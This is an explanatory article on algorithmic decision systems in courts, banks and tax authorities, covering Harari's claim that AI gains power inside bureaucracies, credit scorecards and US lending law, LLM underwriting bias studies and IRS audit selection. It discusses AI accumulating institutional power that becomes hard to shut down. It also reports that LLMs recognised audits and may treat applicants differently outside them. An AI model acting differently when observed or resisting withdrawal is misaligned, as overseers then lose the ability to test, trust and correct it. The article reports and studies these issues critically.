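# Algorithmic decision systems in courts, banks and tax authorities: how AI works inside bureaucracy

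## What does it mean to call bureaucracy a native environment for AI?

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes, recommends or prepares a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, tax authorities to choose which returns to audit, welfare agencies to calculate benefits, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some consist of rules that programmers wrote by hand decades ago. Others are statistical models trained on past cases. The newest use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read, write and reason over documents, or AI agents. These agents are LLM-based systems that use tools to carry out several steps with some autonomy.

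Nearly all of these systems run inside bureaucracies. A loan department and a court registry both apply written rules to written records, and software can do that without acting on the physical world. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that bureaucracy is AI's natural habitat, where it can gain power without a body. Whether he is right depends on what a bureaucracy is and where the people inside one get their power.

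### Offices, rules and files

The standard description of bureaucracy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. His *Bureaucracy* (1921) lists what distinguishes modern officials from the courtiers and trusted companions through whom earlier rulers governed. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility, and rules limit what its holder may command. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one through a regulated procedure. Offices conduct business through written documents, which they keep on file. Officials need training because they work by general rules that take time to learn. An agency with the legal power to regulate a matter is supposed to do so through general rules that apply to everyone, whereas earlier rulers granted privileges and favours case by case.

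Weber found the same structure in private firms, churches and political parties, so his description applies to a bank's credit department as much as to a tax office. He wrote that the more fully a bureaucracy develops, the more it excludes love, hatred and everything else that cannot be calculated.

Bureaucratic work suits software largely because each step starts from a record and ends in one. In a claim for housing benefit, the claimant enters income, rent and household size on a form. An official compares the entries with the thresholds in a regulation and writes an award or a refusal into the file, and a payments office then transfers any money due. A program that reads the form and writes the decision does the official's entire job in that claim. Other people carry out the physical consequences of official decisions later. A bailiff removes furniture, or a prison officer locks a cell,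 because a document authorises it.

Actual offices are messier than Weber's model. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, stresses that Weber was constructing an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model, and that the habit of applying the term to any traditional administration comes from his later readers. Officials also visit homes and ring colleagues, and they sometimes notice that a claimant has misunderstood the question. Regulations contain words such as "reasonable" and "good cause" that no threshold captures. For decades those words marked the point where coded rules stopped and an official took over. LLMs have moved that point because they can take in a doctor's letter or a rambling statement as readily as a number, though this doesn't mean they can judge it well. Records can also be false, and neither a program nor an official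 will discover that from the file alone.

### Harari's argument

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with the magazine Noema, Harari thinks people are wrong to conclude that all is well just because they see no robot army coming. Films such as *The Terminator* have taught them to picture dangerous AI as a machine that gets loose, mines metal, builds factories and assembles such an army.

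Harari agrees with them about the robots. He imagines the best lawyer in the United States, an expert in corporate tax who cannot bake a cookie or make a pair of shoes. This person would be weaker than any lion in the savannah, but is stronger than all the world's lions together inside the American legal system, because a lawyer who knows how to use that system can draw on its full power. An AI system alone in the savannah would not raise an army either, but in a bank or a media company it can work through an existing institution, and people are already installing it there. Harari therefore expects the orders to come from billions of "AI bureaucrats" in hospitals, schools and armies.

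Harari cites social media feeds as evidence that even crude software can have such effects. Companies programmed their algorithms to keep people on the site, and the algorithms learned to promote hatred, fear and greed because these served that goal. According to Harari, nobody at the companies had intended this. The example supports the claim that simple software in a central position can do unplanned damage on a large scale. It is less directly relevant to bureaucracies, because a feed competes for attention and cannot order anyone to repay a debt.

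In May 2026 Harari returned to the subject in the Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Linacre College, Oxford. Judging by an edited Chinese transcript, Sina's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026), and a summary of the recording, Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, his main addition was the claim that every intelligence depends on surroundings that something else built. He was answering critics who object that a chess program is strong only on a board that people made, and only while a power station supplies the current. A human being on Mars, he replied, would do about as well as a chess program in the jungle, and human beings manage on Earth only because trees, bacteria and insects made it habitable over four billion years. Ancient microbes, for example, filled the atmosphere with the oxygen that other organisms came to depend on. He suggested that people have spent some thousands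 of years filling their world with words, data and procedures, and that AI may thrive on those in the same way.

Harari also argued in the lecture that the purpose of bureaucracy is to help strangers cooperate. One human would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee, but a million humans would easily beat a million chimpanzees because humans can cooperate this way. Bankers, lawyers, accountants and bishops make this possible by using words and records to create trust between people who will never meet. No lawyer remembers every law and no accountant remembers every transaction of a bank, but an AI system can. Harari therefore forecast that AI bankers would decide on loans, AI administrators on university places and AI judges on prison sentences. He also thought people might stop trusting one another and trust only algorithms, and that AI systems might learn to trust each other in arrangements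 no human understands.

### Skill or authority?

The interview assumed that an AI is competent in only one narrow field, which is no longer true. Harari described the AIs of 2024 as idiots outside their field, like AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go and could do nothing else, and he called the lawyer an "idiot savant" to make the comparison work. That was already a poor description of ChatGPT, which he mentions in the same interview. It fits none of the leading models of 2026, each of which handles law, programming and medicine.

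The argument still holds if AI is not narrow. Narrowness was a concession in the argument, which is that even a system that can do only one thing becomes powerful if an institution runs on that thing. A system that can do many things meets that condition in more offices. The Oxford version, in which every intelligence depends on its surroundings, does not assume narrowness. By January 2026 Harari had also moved from an argument about narrow expertise to one about language. Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026) reports him warning about AI in the fields where language is power, including law and finance. The savannah half of the comparison is now less reassuring, however, because software with general abilities is not so obviously helpless outside the institution.

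Harari also insists that AI is an agent, something that learns by itself and surprises its makers. He told his Oxford audience that an automatic coffee machine is not an agent, because it only follows its program. Yet much of the software that has harmed people in public offices also only followed its program. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, raised unlawful welfare debts with arithmetic that a clerk could have done on paper. In a later talk in Milan, Harari described a banker who cannot use an axe but clears a forest by moving documents through the financial system. Commenting on that talk in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, the adviser Mark Neely (2026) finds its forecasts speculative but keeps the narrower claim that a system has institutional power once an organisation connects its outputs to decisions, money and permissions, whether or not anyone calls it an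 agent.

If the connection is what counts, Harari's example of the lawyer is less straightforward than he suggests. He attributes her power to skill, but a lawyer who loses her licence can no longer represent a client in court, even though she knows as much as she did the day before. Her power came from the licence, the client who hired her and the court's duty to answer her filings. Weber described officials in similar terms. Rules assign and limit their authority to command, and when one official leaves, the office passes to the next. On this view, a model that has memorised every statute still cannot refuse anyone a loan unless a bank acts on its output, and the bank can stop doing so. The comparison with fish in the ocean and monkeys in the forest, which Harari also used at Oxford, fails here because a program, unlike an animal in its habitat, needs somebody to give it a place in a decision.

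Harari would answer that withdrawing AI is harder than promising to withdraw it. In the interview he accepts that a company can shut down a system that malfunctions in one place. But he calls it unrealistic to expect the same once AI is used throughout all the world's armies, hospitals and schools, and compares shutting it down then to pulling the plug on the Industrial Revolution. Weber had a related worry about human officials. In *Bureaucrats rule the world, not leaders*, the philosopher Sandy Berkovski recounts that Weber thought an established administration practically indestructible, and traces officials' hold on power to their training, the knowledge that accumulates in their files, and secrecy.

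These objections are strongest when authority is withdrawn on a large scale or late. An institution can take authority away from a single system, as Australia eventually did with Robodebt. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers and rebuilt its files around a program keeps the legal right to switch the program off, but it may have nobody left to do the work. A system can also gain authority that nobody formally granted it. If officials sign whatever it recommends, the system in effect decides, and its skill, or its appearance of skill, then matters a great deal.

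Harari's conclusion therefore holds in an amended form. AI can become powerful in a bureaucracy without robots, general intelligence or even learning, but its power depends on the rules people set or fail to set.

### From the counter to the code

The people who set those terms are seldom the ones a claimant meets. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other officials who deal with the public face to face. Their rules were too general and their caseloads too heavy for them simply to carry out instructions. They used their discretion, the room that rules leave an official to judge the individual case, to decide whom to believe, whom to hurry along and when to overlook a missing form. Lipsky argued that these decisions, added together, were the policy that citizens received, whatever the legislature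 had passed.

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed bureaucracy. In a "screen-level bureaucracy", an official still handles each case, but through a form on a screen, and the software determines which questions appear and which answers are allowed. In a "system-level bureaucracy", the software processes the case from start to finish. Their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines. A camera photographs a speeding car, a computer matches the number plate to an owner, and a fine goes out by post without an official looking at the case. Officials still answer questions and deal with objections, but discretion has moved to the people who turn the statute into code and choose which databases to consult.

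*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how much such a choice can matter. A programmer writes a rule that denies a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months without a break. The rule is short, public and neutral in its wording, but it may exclude women who have taken maternity leave. A caseworker might have noticed the first such woman and made an exception, whereas the program applies the threshold to all of them until somebody changes the code.

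The older arrangement had its own injustices, because a caseworker's discretion leaves room for prejudice and favouritism as well as mercy. Two claimants with identical papers could get different answers from different caseworkers. Code treats identical entries the same way and leaves a trail that an auditor can follow, but a mistake in it affects everyone's cases, where an official's mistake would have affected only the cases that official handled.

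### Five types of system

How well designers understand their own systems depends on the technology. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish five types of AI system in public administration. They separate two types only where a technical difference changes what people can do, for instance whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic, so better accuracy alone does not create a new type.

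Hand-coded systems apply rules that people wrote. Examples include the platforms that determine eligibility for public benefits in several American states, such as Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN. Their failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from code that distorted the policy. Anyone with access can read each rule, though several thousand interacting rules may be more than any one person can grasp. Scholars disagree about whether to call such software AI.

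In a glass-box system the rules come from data, but an expert can still read them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to give families a risk score from 1 to 20, which estimates how likely child abuse or neglect is. The score comes from a logistic regression, which multiplies each recorded factor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights are based on old child welfare records, so they can reproduce past inequalities, but an auditor can check them to see which factors raise a family's score.

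A black-box system, such as a deep neural network, has learned a logic that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect. Rystrøm and colleagues give an example from a private personnel office. Amazon trained a program on ten years of résumés, and it learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. No single rule contained the bias, and Amazon scrapped the program. Auditors have to test such systems from outside, by feeding in cases and comparing the results.

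General-purpose systems are black boxes that a developer has trained on a broad task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and that an agency then adapts to its own purposes, often using only written instructions. The agency needs less technical expertise but also has less control, because an outside company chose the data and built the model. In 2024, New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to help business owners with local regulations, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Current models may not make the same mistake, but Rystrøm and colleagues blame the city's failure to test the system on local law before launch, and a better model would still need that testing. The case is also a reason to be cautious about Harari's picture of the machine that remembers every law, since the chatbot wrote so fluently that business owners had no sign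 it had the law wrong.

Agentic systems are general-purpose models that can also act, using tools to pursue a goal through a series of steps. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot, and the state is now rebuilding it around an LLM that can query government databases on its own initiative. The long-term plan is for it to coordinate the agent systems of different agencies. Checking each output afterwards is no longer enough for such systems, and somebody must also be able to monitor and stop them while they run. Agents that act for citizens may also multiply the requests an office receives.

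Researchers often mix these types up. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found that 31% used one type of system to motivate their work but studied another, while 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. A warning about neural networks may not apply to a benefits calculator, and evidence that caseworkers can understand a simple formula does not show that they can understand an LLM.

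### Opacity, accountability and contestability

Opacity means that the people affected, or the officials, cannot find out how a system or an agency reached a decision. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and bear consequences if it was wrong. Contestability means that an affected person can in practice challenge a decision and get it changed.

Opacity, the lack of a way to appeal and the lack of accountability are separate problems, and more transparency does not solve all three. A benefit threshold can be published in a regulation while the claimant has no working route of appeal. A tribunal can rehear a case from the beginning and reverse the outcome without learning why a neural network refused the applicant. Accountability can fail even where the logic is plain, if the official points to the software, the agency to the vendor and the vendor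 to the agency's instructions. Users can ask an LLM for its reasons, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the answer may sound authoritative and still not reflect the actual basis of the decision.

### How much of this is in use?

Most US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists in its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* gives a total of 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Of the 2025 uses, 1,818 were deployed or on trial. GovExec (2026) reports that 445 of the 3,611 uses, about one in eight, are high-impact. Under OMB's rules, a use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact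 uses.

The larger figure is a poor guide to the number of algorithmic decision systems because it counts document summarisers and question-answering chatbots as well as software that helps to decide about people. It also omits some uses, since OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to certify that they use certain common commercial products without listing each instance, and exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from that certification. Agencies must still list high-impact uses individually, so the figure of 445 is more informative, though FedScoop notes that agencies differ considerably in how they disclose these uses. It is also unclear how much of the growth since 2024 reflects new uses. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both new uses and better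 reporting, together with a jump in NASA's list.

An agency must test any system labelled high-impact, assess its effects on people's rights, have someone independent review it, monitor it and offer a way to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the agencies' own entries, counts 16 systems with a recorded appeal process. Many of the other entries leave that field blank, so the true number may be higher.

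## How does a bank's system decide on a loan, and what reasons does it give?

Unlike federal agencies, banks do not have to publish a list of their systems. Credit scoring is still easier to follow than most automated decisions, because textbooks describe its methods and US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused.

A hypothetical applicant asks a bank for a one-year car loan of $10,000. She enters her income, her rent and how long she has lived at her address on a form. The bank buys her credit report from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from lenders. The report shows how old her accounts are, how much of her card limits she uses, whether she has paid late and how many lenders have recently looked at her file. A scorecard turns each entry into points, and the total is her risk score. In credit, a high score means low risk.

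### From the file to a score

To build a scorecard, analysts label past borrowers as repayers or defaulters and group them by age, time at address and other characteristics. Each group gets a "weight of evidence", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share of all repayers to its share of all defaulters. A group with 20% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69. A group with equal shares has a weight of zero. Logistic regression, the method behind Allegheny County's family screening score, then estimates how much each characteristic should count. The weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will repay.

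Lenders rescale that logarithm into a friendlier number:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

*Credit Risk Scorecards*, a textbook by Naeem Siddiqi, gives an example in which a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 50 to 1 (50 borrowers repay for each one who defaults) and every additional 20 points to double the odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 (0.6931) to their logarithm, so the factor that multiplies the logarithm has to be 20 / 0.6931, or 28.85. The logarithm of 50 is 3.912, which multiplied by the factor gives 112.88. Subtracting this from 600 gives an offset of 487.12.

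On this scale, adding points multiplies the odds of repayment, so an applicant who loses 20 points on one item has half the odds, whatever else is in her file. In one of Siddiqi's sample scorecards, applicants aged 18 to 22 get 12 points for their age and those over 44 get 51. US law generally forbids lenders to discriminate by age, but it allows certain scoring systems to consider it.

### The cut-off and the price

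Lenders normally choose the highest default rate they will accept and refuse everyone whose score implies a higher one. If a bank sets its cut-off at 600, it refuses an applicant who scores 580, even though her odds of repaying are 25 to 1.

Of 26 people with her score, 25 would have repaid. Those 25 are false positives, people the system wrongly flagged as bad risks. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, is below 4% at that score. The scorecard is still working as intended, because one default can cost a bank the profit on dozens of good loans. Siddiqi treats the cut-off as a business decision, and a lender that wants more market share can lower it. But the bank will not learn from its own records that it turned away 25 good customers, because people it refuses never get the chance to repay.

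Another lender might accept her and charge more. In a simplified case, the lender needs a 5% return to cover its costs and profit, and loses the whole loan if she defaults. The 25 borrowers who repay must make up for the one who does not, so each has to pay back 1.05 × 26/25 = 1.092 times the loan, an interest rate of 9.2%.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Expected share of defaults | Interest rate needed |
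|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 100 to 1 | 1.0% | 6.05% |
| 600 | 50 to 1 | 2.0% | 7.10% |
| 580 | 25 to 1 | 3.8% | 9.20% |
| 560 | 12.5 to 1 | 7.4% | 13.40% |

Real pricing also accounts for when people default. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses internal data from a US online lending platform that approves and prices personal loans without human intervention. For each period of a loan, the platform subtracts the amount it expects to recover from the outstanding principal, then multiplies the difference by the probability of default. It adds up the results and divides the total by the original loan amount. The higher this figure, the higher the return the platform aims for.

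### How lost points become reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b) of Regulation B, stating only that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

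A scorecard makes this fairly easy. Siddiqi gives the example of an applicant scored on nine items, on a different scale from the one above. He compares each item with a neutral score of 31, the points an item would earn if its weight of evidence were zero. The applicant got 20 points for recent credit inquiries, 22 for postal code, 25 for the share of credit limits in use and 30 for the worst payment rating on file. The other five items all scored above 31. The top three reasons for refusal are the items furthest below neutral, which are inquiries, postal code and use of credit limits.

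The reasons a lender gives can depend on which average it compares the applicant's points with. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, accepts several methods in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender may use the average for all applicants, or the average for those who passed at or just above the cut-off. In another of Siddiqi's examples, the average applicant gets 27 points for time at address, and someone who has lived there for 7 to 18 months gets 25. If those who only just passed averaged 24, the short residence would count against that applicant under the first method but not the second, and a letter based on either method would be lawful.

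The letter can also be very short. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can simply write "length of residence." Reasons this brief are enough for her to spot an error, such as an inquiry from a lender she never approached, but they don't tell her how many points she lacked or whether paying off a credit card would have made up the difference.

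If an officer makes the final decision, the lender's reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the officer's review. Lenders must also give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile" (the CFPB's example), even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

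### What changes with machine learning

A machine-learned model can produce a score that looks like the old one. Siddiqi's formula works for any model that estimates odds, and *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes a way to match a new model's output to an existing scale, including the number of points that doubles the odds. But the items that go into the score no longer have fixed points.

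Suppose a model gives 600 points to someone with a long credit history and low card balances. High balances alone lower the score to 590, as does a short history alone, but an applicant with both gets only 540. She would gain 50 points if she paid off her cards, and also 50 if her history were longer. Both changes together would gain her only 60, so the two reasons cannot each account for 50 points of the loss. Some explanation methods would assign 30 points to each, but that is a convention for dividing the loss, and neither change alone would raise her score by 30.

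If a decision depended on only two items, the lender could describe how they combined. But Coots and colleagues note that underwriting models for online lending often use thousands of variables, and a letter has room for about four reasons. The law requires the lender to give the principal reasons, though "principal" has no single agreed meaning in such a model.

### The law in 2026

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they had to give applicants specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms. In a circular the following year, it warned them not to tick the nearest item on the official sample form if that was not the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and a bank that fails to give them because nobody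 can understand its neural network is still breaking the regulation. But applicants can no longer point to current CFPB guidance that addresses this excuse directly. In the European Union, applicants rely instead on data protection law, which the Court of Justice has interpreted in cases about the credit agencies SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The CFPB made a larger change to discrimination law in April 2026, when it issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), stating that ECOA does not provide for disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender cannot justify it. Regulation B had recognised this "effects test" since 1977. The new rule took effect on 21 July.

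The CFPB bases its case mainly on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action. The CFPB finds no such language in ECOA, only support for such claims in committee reports from the 1970s. It also fears that lenders worried about unequal outcomes will consider race when they design their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many opponents read the text differently, and many argued that the effects test matters more as AI spreads. The CFPB replied that policy arguments cannot override the law.

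Supporters of the rule point out that ECOA still forbids a lender to intentionally use a stand-in for race. But if a model relies on variables that together track race, and nobody at the bank knows, there is no intention to prove, and a comparison of outcomes may be the only evidence that anything is wrong. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that even before the rule took effect, the CFPB had told Congress that its supervisors were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

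Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims, because the Fair Housing Act separately allows them. In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expects the rule to mainly affect credit cards, personal loans and car loans, which would include the hypothetical applicant's loan. State laws still apply. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

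The federal rule is also being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced on 29 October that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers had sued. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit over the rule.

### Do algorithms lend fairly?

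An applicant cannot tell from a letter with accurate reasons whether the bank treats people like her worse than others. To find out, researchers need data on many loans and have to separate discrimination from differences in risk.

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace separated discrimination from credit risk by studying US mortgages on which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, take over the risk of default. The companies charge for this according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the price of the home). Credit risk to the lender therefore can't explain why one borrower pays more interest than another in the same cell of the grid. Black and Latino borrowers paid more than other borrowers in the same cell. Including loans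 insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the difference cost them over $450 million a year. Online lenders, which take the loan officer out of the process, had gaps similar to those of other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and smaller gaps on federally insured loans.

Better prediction can also widen gaps between groups, even when the model has no errors. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with logistic regression and with machine learning, then simulated a lending market under each. A more flexible model can help a lender find complicated patterns of risk, or it can reconstruct a trait such as race from other variables. The simulated gaps in interest rates came mostly from finding complicated patterns of risk. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new technology.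 According to a summary by the research organisation FinRegLab, the study estimates that approvals would probably rise in every group, while average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Both could happen because a lender that distinguishes risks more finely may accept people it used to refuse and charge them a high rate. The simulation used past loans and does not record what lenders did after they changed models.

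*How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, showed that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information. For example, two groups might have the same average default risk of 4%, and a lender might refuse anyone whose risk appears to be above 3%. In the group with long files, the lender can identify the people whose risk is only 1%. In the group with thin files, everyone looks like a 4% risk, so the lender refuses them all, including the safe ones. A better algorithm can't solve this problem, because the payments missing from the files were never recorded. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approvals.

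Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans that the online platform had funded in 2019, comparing its annual returns by borrowers' race and sex. If a lender prices risk correctly, returns should be similar across groups, and a higher return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged it. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women returned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. The platform had thus given Black borrowers and men relatively favourable prices. It did not intend to, since its target returns for those groups were among the highest.

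Coots and colleagues trace the differences to a model that underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but fair-lending law forbids it. This is a version of the conflict between fairness measures that also arises with risk scores in court. The evidence is limited because the platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables. They also estimated race and gender from names and addresses. The returns come only from people who got a loan, so the researchers cannot tell from them whether the platform wrongly refused others.

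These findings do not contradict the higher mortgage rates that Bartlett and his co-authors found. A platform can underestimate the risk of personal loans to one group while mortgage lenders charge members of the same group extra for reasons unrelated to risk. An audit of one lender is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both use machine learning.

### Language models as underwriters

In the newest experiments, an LLM acts as the underwriter, the person or program that assesses a loan application. For *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues took real US mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They made a second version of each that kept the applicant's finances the same but moved the home to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan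 area. Four small open models then judged 8,373 such pairs under four sets of instructions.

Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the white-neighbourhood versions. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. Among the New York Hispanic pairs where it refused both versions, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones. An applicant refused for "Other" has no specific claim, such as one about her debts, that she can check and dispute.

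Some reasons had no basis in the file, as when one model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods although the applications contained none. This is a deeper problem than the one with machine-learned scores. A scorecard's reasons come from the same calculation as its decision, but an LLM's may have little to do with how it decided. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests seven LLMs for influences that they leave out of their stated reasoning, on tasks that include loan approval.

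Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. With a general instruction to comply with ECOA, the disparity in "Other" became more common across the four models.

These numbers are not a forecast for banks. The models have seven or eight billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The prompt also left out credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. It stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a bank could omit. Agarwal and colleagues also used a chat format that most of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the fairness instructions.

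Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) got a very different result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent five models 40,726 requests about loans, jobs and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 preplanned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Their method did detect artificial disparities they had planted to test it. But the models almost always recognised an obvious audit, so they may not treat applicants as equally in ordinary use. A model may also be careful about names but not neighbourhood statistics, or the reverse.

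A model can also treat applicants unequally even when its decisions are the same. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) measures both which answer a model gives and how strongly it favours approval over refusal for Black and white names at the same credit score. A small difference in the strength of that preference may change no decisions at one cut-off but many at another.

### What lenders use

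The established tools for US mortgages are automated underwriting systems such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, which check an application against the criteria of the company that would buy the loan and return a recommendation. Online personal lenders rely on machine-learned scores, and many traditional lenders also use them. It is much less clear how many lenders use an LLM in the decision. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of 38% of lenders using AI in 2024, but this includes software that sorts documents as well as software that scores risk.

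Freddie Mac issued a mandatory AI governance framework in December 2025 and Fannie Mae followed in April 2026, so lenders that sell them loans must document and oversee their AI. Federal banking agencies, by contrast, have adopted a more flexible approach to supervising banks' models, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also use software to monitor existing customers for money laundering. It compares their transactions with rules or learned patterns and raises an alert when any match. A typical rule flags repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, because US banks must report cash transactions above that amount. An analyst then dismisses the alert or files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury.

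Most alerts do not result in a report. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, published figures from 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports, or 4% of the alerts. Even when a bank files a report, it has only a suspicion. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 in takings every week can trigger the same rule as someone splitting up criminal proceeds.

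The shopkeeper has fewer ways to find out what happened than a refused borrower does. US law forbids the bank to tell a customer that it has filed a report, and the bank can close the account if it decides the account is not worth the risk. ECOA's duty to give reasons applies to credit, so it does not normally cover closing an ordinary deposit account.

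## How does a tax authority choose whom to check?

A tax authority, like a bank that screens payments for money laundering, holds far more records than its staff can examine. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received about 148 million individual returns for the 2014 tax year and audited 0.53% of them. Software chose many of the audited returns, and officials chose others with its help.

The figures come from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which also describes in unusual detail how selection works. The IRS described its selection processes to members of the research team but limited what they could publish, so that taxpayers could not use the information to avoid an audit. It keeps the details of its selection methods confidential, whereas a refused borrower in the United States can at least demand the bank's main reasons.

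### From the return to the audit letter

Some checking happens before anyone considers an audit. Employers report wages to the IRS, so a computer can detect when a taxpayer declares $40,000 but her employer reported $46,000. The IRS can then adjust the return. It also corrects arithmetic errors and rejects benefits that a person's age or reported income rules out. When two people claim the same child, it may send them a "soft notice" and let them resolve the conflict themselves. As a result, many of the returns with the clearest evidence of error are never audited.

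The harder cases involve facts that no employer reports, such as a plumber's cash income or whether a child lived with the person who claimed her. For these, the IRS runs many separate programmes. Some use simple rules, some rely on an examiner's reading, and others rank returns by a risk score from a statistical model. In programmes that consider the whole return, an examiner looks at the highest-ranked returns and picks the issues to pursue.

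The Dependent Database is the programme that matters most for low-income taxpayers. It checks claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of people on low and middle incomes even if they owe no tax. The database combines rules with risk scores and draws on custody decisions, birth records and prison records as well as the tax return. In 2014 it selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, and no examiner reviewed its choices before the audits began.

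Fraudsters who file in someone else's name to steal a refund are a separate problem. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports on a conference where Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS's return integrity work, described the process. Machine-learning models look for anomalies, and the IRS sorts the returns that contain them into what Clifford called "buckets". It then compares those returns with other data to judge the risk of identity theft or fraud. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* describes one tool that weighs the output of several models before it flags a return for a person to review.

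An audit usually begins with a letter. Around 70% of audits take place by post, and these tend to concern only a few issues. A claimant might have to prove that her nephew lived with her for more than half the year. If she doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim. About two-thirds of EITC audits begin before the refund goes out, so those claimants wait for the money while the audit runs. Claimants can appeal within the IRS or go to court.

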